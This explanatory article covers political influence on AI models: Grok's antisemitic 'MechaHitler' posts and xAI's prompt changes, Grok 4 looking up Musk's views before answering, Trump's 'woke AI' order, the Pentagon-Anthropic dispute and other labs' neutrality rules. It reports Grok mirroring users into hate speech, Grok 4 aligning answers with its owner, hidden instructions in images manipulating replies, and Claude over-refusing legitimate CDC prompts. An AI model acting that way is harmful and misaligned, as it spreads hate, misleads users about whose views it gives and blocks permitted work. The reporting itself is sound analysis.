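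The prompts xAI publishes have not always been complete. The company copied them to GitHub by hand, and in July 2025 Willison found that a line it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared there. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing its chat products' prompts. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on GitHub, still lists its collection of Grok prompts there, but the listing alone does not show whether they match the ones Grok currently uses.

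## Grok in July 2025: the "politically incorrect" instruction and the antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier, xAI had published new instructions telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and some users assumed these had caused the posts. xAI blamed a different set of instructions, which it said a software update had added by mistake. It had also disowned the prompt edits of February and May, but the instructions it published in July were official policy. They followed weeks of complaints from Musk about Grok's politics.

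### From Musk's complaints to the shutdown

In June, an X user criticised Grok as too progressive for saying that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Multiple studies support that statement, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. But Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that he wanted a new version to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling in gaps and removing mistakes.

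On 21 June, Musk asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training Grok on such replies without checking them would have made it less accurate.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. That weekend, Grok wrote that cuts to weather services by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in floods in Texas. It also wrote, in reply to a user, that Jewish executives dominate the major Hollywood studios, and that critics say this fills films with progressive themes "some view as subversive".

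xAI added the new lines to its public copy of Grok's prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. They told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events, but to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Grok was also not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, provided that they were "well substantiated".

By Tuesday morning, users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. When the same user asked about electing more Republicans, Grok said this was not inherently bad. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new instructions.

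The posts that forced xAI to act came later that day. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died at a Christian summer camp in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism", and added "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. A user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. When another user asked why, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and later described its use of the name as "pure satire", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

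xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, deleted many of the posts and said that it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That night it also removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Users could still talk to Grok privately, Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". The same day, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, as it had already planned.

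### What xAI said had happened

xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" late on Friday 11 July, Pacific time, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In its full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, the company traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update changed software "upstream" of the reply bot, meaning software that runs before the bot produces an answer. It added a set of "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had stopped using, to the ones the bot was meant to follow. They stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other Grok service.

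To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. They blamed three of the added lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise matching the earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly, so it reinforced any hate speech in them.

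The published and the added instructions had a similar political message, but only the added ones told Grok to copy a user's tone.

| | Published on Sunday 6 July | Added on Monday 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| How they came into use | xAI chose to add them | A software update added them by mistake, according to xAI |
| Political correctness | Make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Do not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" |
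| News media | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Do not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" |
| Evidence | Look for diverse sources that represent all parties | Give no links or citations, and say when guessing |
| Tone | No instruction reported | Reflect the tone of the post and reply like a human |

xAI's account therefore makes the return of the old instructions an accident, but someone at the company had still written them. The line about mainstream authority also closely matches the prompt that xAI had published and endorsed in May, so at least some of the "deprecated" text had been official policy less than two months earlier.

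The statement also says that xAI normally tests each new model, and then tests the reply bot with its prompt against the kinds of people who use X. The statement does not explain why these tests failed to catch the update. After the "white genocide" replies in May, xAI had promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. The July update went live at night, xAI noticed the bad replies the next morning, and the bot kept running until mid-afternoon.

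xAI said it had deleted the added instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the posts and set up more monitoring and checks before release. It did not abandon its political instructions. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also told Grok to treat subjective views from X users as biased, as well as those from the media, and let it ignore demands for a partisan answer.

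### How much each cause could explain

xAI's explanation cannot cover everything, because Grok's answer about Jewish executives came before the faulty update. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* cites a report of that answer from Sunday, and the update went live late on Monday. The answer was much milder than praise for Hitler and followed a leading question. Still, Grok was repeating an antisemitic stereotype at least a day before the 16 hours that xAI described.

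The published instructions appeared on GitHub after that earlier answer, but they could still have caused it, because xAI copied its prompts there by hand and may have used the lines before publishing them. They are a more convincing explanation for Grok's partisan remarks about Democrats, since an instruction to distrust the media could easily make a chatbot rely more on other sources, such as the Heritage Foundation.

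Experts disagreed about whether the published instructions could also explain the posts praising Hitler. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *No Grok No* (2025) that the published line could not have caused the posts alone, and that adding it to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar. Grok 4's prompt contained the same line that week, but xAI then reported different faults in Grok 4. This supports Mowshowitz, though it is only suggestive because Grok 4 is a different model.

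The added instructions fit Tuesday's posts better. A line telling Grok to reflect the tone of a thread explains why it became more extreme as users encouraged it. It also fits Mowshowitz's observation that, by all reports, the private version of Grok kept behaving normally. If both versions ran on the same model, as seems likely, training alone cannot explain what went wrong on X. Some of the bad replies were also not about Jews. Will Stancil, a commentator, complained that Grok was publishing violent rape fantasies about members of the public, which is easier to explain if the bot followed its users too readily than if it was obeying a political instruction.

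But an instruction to match a user's tone should not be enough to make a well-trained model praise Hitler. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, made this point in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, before xAI published its explanation. He said he would prevent hateful answers during fine-tuning, or at least run separate software to detect them. Relying on a system prompt for this, he said, would be like attaching an aeroplane's wings "with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the published prompt line. xAI's promise to block hate speech before Grok posts suggests that on Tuesday it had no such filter or one that worked badly.

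Musk's own comments also point to training. He had spent weeks promising to retrain Grok, and Mowshowitz considered fine-tuning the most likely explanation, for lack of a better one. Mowshowitz also thought it possible that training on a narrow set of bad answers had affected the rest of Grok's behaviour. The weekend after the posts, a user complained to Musk that the latest Grok believed, among other things, that human activity drives climate change. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports that Musk replied that when he tries to make Grok less "woke", it too easily turns into "mechahitler". His reply fits poorly with an accident unrelated to the model. If Musk's description is right, the faulty update triggered a problem that his efforts to change Grok's politics had already created or worsened.

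The X posts Grok drew on as it answered probably mattered too. Wyatt Walls, the user who had shared the February instruction, noticed that the 6 July edit had also removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. Without those lines, Grok might have treated a troll's post as a reliable source. X posts are also part of Grok's training data. Hate speech on X rose after Musk bought it, so looser moderation could have made Grok worse by changing that data. Messing accepted that this was possible, but said it was hard to know without seeing it. Changes in the training data also could not explain why Grok became so much worse in a day.

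Musk's claim that users had manipulated Grok is partly true. Many users were trying to provoke it, and people shared the worst results. Mowshowitz also warned that a message to Grok can contain hidden instructions, for example inside an image, so a screenshot may not show everything that produced a reply. Messing agreed that fully protecting a model against manipulation is hard, but did not think manipulation explained all the pro-Nazi posts. Some contained Nazi references that, according to Engadget, nobody had asked for.

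The most plausible explanation combines these causes. The published instructions pushed Grok to the right, and the added ones made it copy the people it was talking to. A model with stronger training against hate speech would probably have resisted both. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed without Grok's training data, a record of any fine-tuning in early July and the complete input behind each post. xAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing its ablation results, which would show how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line.

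Musk probably did not want these posts. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of xAI, argued that Musk would have prevented them if he had known they were coming. They embarrassed the company and forced it to switch Grok off. The posts are therefore poor evidence that xAI was imposing Musk's views. The published instructions are much better evidence, because xAI wrote them deliberately and kept the main one after the scandal.

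### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which works through a question in steps and shows a version of those steps. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions* reported that a caption on the screen read "Considering Elon Musk's views". Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

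The programmer Simon Willison got the same result on his first attempt (*Grok*, 2025). Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". AFP confirmed similar behaviour when it asked Grok whether humans should colonise Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025). The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok also searched for Musk's views when users asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

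Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, and then for its search tool's instructions, to check whether xAI had told it to look up Musk's posts. Neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt instead included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial subject.

Grok's prompt says that xAI built it, and Grok had learned that Musk owns xAI. Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred from this that it should look for Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own. Two variations support this. In one user's test, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Grok seemed to search for Musk's views only when it treated the question as one about itself.

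Techdirt cited Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who said that Grok had tried to hide the searches, and it called this "deliberate deception". But Grok displayed the searches to Howard and Willison, and it readily repeated its prompt when Willison asked. Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended.

xAI largely confirmed his explanation on 15 July. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinion. Knowing that xAI had built it, Grok then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI did not explain why the model thought it should agree with the company. That tendency could have come from fine-tuning, or from the many articles that describe Grok as Musk's chatbot.

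xAI's immediate fix was another change to the prompt. Grok's responses now had to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt two days earlier had already said that following its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that a fix to the model itself was coming. The statement of 15 July mentioned only the prompts. A prompt can stop a model from running a search, but the model may still have learned its owner's views in training and lean towards them without leaving a visible trace.

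The same statement described a second fault, in which the antisemitic posts affected Grok's later answers. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI told Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity.

According to xAI, an employee shielded Musk in February without being asked to. In July, the model itself looked up Musk's views without being instructed to. Staff at a platform can also guess what the owner wants, but a written content policy cannot search for the owner's latest posts as the model can.

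### The New York Times test

These incidents involved faults that xAI corrected. A New York Times test, published in September 2025, measured the effect of the prompts that xAI chose to use. According to The Decoder, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through xAI's interface for outside developers. This let them attach the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates and compare the answers. They asked the questions repeatedly and examined thousands of answers, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

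With the prompts in use by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, most strongly on government and the economy. A version that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't use the public prompt, gave more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that the system prompt caused much of the slant, because the reporters could change it without changing the rest of the system.

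The test cannot show what xAI changed through training, because using an old prompt does not restore the earlier model. It also left out the threads that Grok reads on X, so it probably understates how much the public bot's answers varied. Like Rozado's earlier tests of Grok, it measured the political lean of the answers, not their accuracy.

Some answers changed after Musk complained about them, which is stronger evidence that he was personally involved. One was about political violence. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked "neutral statistics". Musk's complaint about "legacy media" came in June. With the prompt from 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". The answer that had annoyed Musk was about which side's violence was deadlier, so even a correct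 count of incidents does not refute it.

In another case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok's answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk publicly promised to "fix that by morning". New England Public Media (2025) reported that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern Musk has often raised. No survey or study could show which answer is correct. A company trying to remove bias might have had Grok set out several views, but the change replaced one contestable opinion with another that Musk shared. This is the clearest example in the Grok cases of a change that imposed a view.

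xAI also kept changing course. With the prompt from 8 July, Grok said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later, new instructions told it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and it called the same idea "subjective fluff" and said that there were only two. On 15 July, xAI went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

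xAI could replace a particular answer overnight, but its broad instructions to distrust the media and be politically incorrect did not make Grok consistently conservative. The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination, and heise online reports that its answers on social subjects had moved further left.

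## US government demands on AI behaviour: the "woke AI" order and the dispute with Anthropic

The changes to Grok came from inside xAI, but the US government has tried to influence AI models from outside, mainly as a customer. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. In February 2026 his administration blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its model, Claude. The order concerns the content of a model's answers, while the dispute with Anthropic began over how customers may use a model.

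### The complaint behind the order

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319, 2025) blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting AI models' output. It gives three examples without naming a company. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

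The pictures of popes and Vikings match an episode in February 2024, when Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The critics were right that a developer's attempt at diversity had produced false pictures of history. But Google described the inaccuracy as an unintended side effect, whereas Trump's order describes a model trained to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Google had also withdrawn the feature 17 months before the order, though no law required it to.

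### The two principles and the exception

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
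- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgments or the user can readily see them.

The exception at the end is broad, and the order also lets vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or test results. A company could therefore sell a model with an openly political slant, as long as its factual answers were truthful. xAI's published instruction about "politically incorrect" claims would arguably qualify, but the hidden instruction of February 2025 to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would not.

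The word "intentionally" limits the ban further. A developer that merely failed to remove a lean its model had learned from internet text would probably not have broken the rule.

### How M-26-04 turns the principles into contracts

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the purchasing rules on 11 December 2025 in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

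Before buying a model, an agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies. The agency must always request some items, and can ask for more if its planned use requires it, for example if the public will use the model.

| Subject | Always requested | Requested if the agency needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The developer's acceptable use policy | |
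| Training | A summary card for the model, system or data | Steps that affect factual accuracy, work done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign or state rules |
| System prompt | | Instructions for answering when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation |
| Output filters | | The types of answer they block |
| Tests | Any scores on the summary card | Results and methods of bias tests, such as matched prompts on political topics |
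| Customers' tools | User guides and a contact point for complaints | Ways to add instructions, compare models or see sources |

Agencies do not always have to request the system prompt. An agency that requested only the required items could therefore miss a slant like the one the New York Times traced to Grok's prompts.

Vought also says agencies should, where practicable, avoid requiring vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agencies should also consider, he says, that many vendors are resellers who may know little about how the developer trained the model.

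Agencies enforce the principles through their contracts with vendors. They should identify the requirements as "material" to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Trump's order gives the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor fails to do so and the agency ends the contract, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

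The rules do not cover national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, although Vought encourages agencies to apply them there where feasible. Agencies also do not have to apply them to models they get under a free open-source licence. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

M-26-04 does not require agencies to publish vendors' disclosures, complaints from staff or terminated contracts. A vendor could also change a model to keep a contract and not say why. This makes it hard for outsiders to trace how the rules have affected models since March 2026.

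### Whether neutrality needs a political standard

Each agency has to decide what counts as an ideological judgment, and some of the order's own examples are easier to assess than others. A tester can check a picture of a Viking against the historical record, and can detect unequal treatment by making the same request about two groups and comparing the results, as the matched prompts in M-26-04 do. Neither check requires taking a political side. The misgendering example concerns a moral judgment, so a tester can call the answer biased only by comparing it with some view of what is reasonable. Most people would reject that answer in such an extreme case, but ordinary political questions are rarely so one-sided.

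The order also contains a political standard of its own. The only dogma it names is DEI, which it defines to include the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a federal employee asked a model why two racial groups differ in average income, an answer that discussed research on systemic racism might count as DEI even if it were truthful. Leaving the research out might satisfy an official looking for DEI but make the answer less accurate. The order lists no right-wing ideas, so a cautious vendor has more reason to remove progressive errors than conservative ones. xAI's instructions to its tutors, which singled out "woke ideology", raised the same problem.

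The administration answers that it does not need to define neutrality in detail, because vendors can disclose their choices and take different approaches. The order directs OMB to avoid "over-prescription", and Vought leaves out the words "such as DEI" when he restates the neutrality principle. That omission makes the purchasing rules more even-handed than the order, though they cannot overrule it. Disclosure probably helps more than the change of wording, since an agency can check whether a vendor has revealed its instructions without judging their politics. A developer that already publishes a neutrality rule, as OpenAI does, may have little left to do. But if an agency considers terminating a contract over particular answers, its officials still have to judge those answers.

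### The government as a customer

The administration presents the order as a purchasing decision. According to the White House, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private AI models work but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The distinction matters for free speech because banning a slanted chatbot restricts what a company can offer the public, while choosing a different one only affects which tools the government uses. A developer could argue, as platforms do about moderation, that training a model to answer in a certain way is protected speech, although it is less clear whose speech a chatbot's answer is.

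A purchasing rule can still affect what the public reads, because a developer that sells agencies the same model it offers everyone else may train that model to suit the government. Separate versions would avoid this. Anthropic has supplied one, Claude Gov, to national security agencies since March 2025.

The law also limits what the government may do to its suppliers. Courts usually weigh a contractor's free speech against the government's practical needs, which gives the government extra leeway. But in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the government loses this leeway when it goes beyond managing its contracts and uses its wider powers to punish a company (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

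### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

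In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

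The two sides seem to have disagreed less about these uses than about who should decide on them. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department little in practice. But Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a reasonable concern for a commander, but Lin found that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see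 how the department used Claude.

### The ultimatum and the blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which excludes a company from supplying sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

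The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Departments that relied on it, such as Defense, had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

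Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the reasons in a memorandum, including that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

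Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The *Missouri v. Biden* decree, also from March, barred threats against platforms over protected speech. It did not cover the Defense Department, but the administration was not applying the decree's principle consistently.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under the second law, which dates from 2018. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her San Francisco court. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts' later rulings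 also differed.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
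| Main reason for the measures | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Blocked the measures | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the company had become riskier partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had also praised Claude for two years while the same limits were in force. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract. Lin pointed out that accepting the department's terms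 would not have removed that risk.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech but found no link between that speech and the designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

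The appeals court's explanation fits the start of the dispute, since Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing government work. It accounts for the scale of the response much less well, because a refused military contract does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude or why defence contractors could not buy it for unrelated work. The appeals court did not have to explain those measures, because only Lin was reviewing them. But the two courts do conflict over the designations, because both relied largely on Michael's memorandum.

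Some criticism of the government came from the right. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objected to officials making flimsy security allegations against companies and attacking them on social media. The libertarian Cato Institute joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

Both rulings remain in force. The Defense Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but other agencies may use it, and Hegseth's wider ban on contractors is void. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse wrote on 20 November that a rehearing was likely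 because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

### Limits on use and rules about answers

The two limits that Hegseth wanted removed were terms in Anthropic's usage policy, which customers promise to follow, not rules for Claude's behaviour. Lin's order distinguishes this policy from Claude's training, which shapes how the model responds, and from safeguards that monitor activity and can sometimes intervene. If the department broke the policy, Anthropic could complain of a breach of contract, but Claude would still answer unless its training had taught it to refuse.

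In 2025, restrictions built into the commercial version of Claude caused it to refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

In court, the government shifted its argument from the contract to the model. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after the department installed it, the government argued instead that the company might train its "moral and policy judgments" into a later version. The appeals court accepted a similar argument, reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and that the department cannot keep using an old version indefinitely.

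This reasoning could affect ordinary behaviour rules. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and each refusal denies the customer something the model could otherwise do. If training counts as manipulation whatever the motive, the department could call many of these refusals a supply chain risk, provided it could also show a danger to national security. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law required deliberate deception. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

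The 2018 law therefore gives the Defense Department a harsher way to pressure developers than the "woke AI" order does. Under the order, a vendor gets time to correct its model and can often comply by disclosing its choices. Anthropic could have avoided the ultimatum only by giving up its limits, and it learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing.

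## Political rules at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and tests of models' political lean

After 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also revisited how their models handle political subjects. OpenAI loosened its Model Spec in February 2025. Meta trained its Llama 4 models to refuse fewer political questions and later took on a conservative activist as an adviser. Anthropic published a test of even-handedness. All three companies said they wanted neutral models, and none is known to have told its models to be "politically incorrect", as xAI did. When outsiders tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, the answers that took a side still almost always leaned left.

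### The changes and their timing

Government pressure over political bias in AI grew during 2025. On 23 January, three days after taking office, Trump signed an order that called for AI systems free from "ideological bias" but required nothing of companies. He signed the "woke AI" order on 23 July, and the purchasing rules in M-26-04 followed on 11 December.

| Change | Date | Stated reason | Position relative to government pressure |
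|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops a line on political neutrality from a policy paper | 13 January 2025 | Streamlining the text | A week before Trump took office |
| OpenAI adds "intellectual freedom" to the Model Spec | 12 February 2025 | Outside feedback and its own research | Three weeks after the first order, five months before the "woke AI" order |
| Meta announces that Llama 4 leans less to the left | 5 April 2025 | Text on the internet had tilted earlier models | Between the two orders |
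| Meta makes Robby Starbuck an adviser on AI bias | 8 August 2025 | Settlement of his lawsuit | 16 days after the "woke AI" order |
| OpenAI publishes a test of political bias | 9 October 2025 | Users must be able to trust ChatGPT to be objective | After the order, before the purchasing rules |
| Anthropic publishes a test of even-handedness | 13 November 2025 | People of all political views should find Claude fair | After the order, four weeks before the purchasing rules |

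For OpenAI and Anthropic, these dates are the only evidence that politics influenced the changes. In Meta's case there is a little more.

### OpenAI's rules on disputed questions

OpenAI committed to neutrality before Trump's second term. It published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The default behaviours listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to a comment quoted by Virtualization Review (2024), the company expected the first of these to be its most contentious principle because people disagree about what is objective.

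The February 2025 version put more weight on answering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced that no idea was "inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model did not cause significant harm. It encouraged models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. The 2024 draft had mainly warned models against influencing people. The 2025 version also counts leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as ways of steering a user.

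In the version of October 2025, OpenAI sets out different rules for different kinds of question:

- On a factual question, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support.
- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery or genocide, it should clearly state that they are wrong.
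- Where there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept them and how good the evidence is.

If the evidence mostly favours one side, an answer that follows the last rule will too, and a test that requires equal space for both sides will record this as a political lean.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes to the document in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, all after Trump's July 2025 order. The changes are mostly about AI agents, mental health and teenagers. None of them mentions politics, although the latest clarifies how models should handle false premises, which people often build into political questions. OpenAI therefore made its most relevant change before the order and has announced nothing comparable since.

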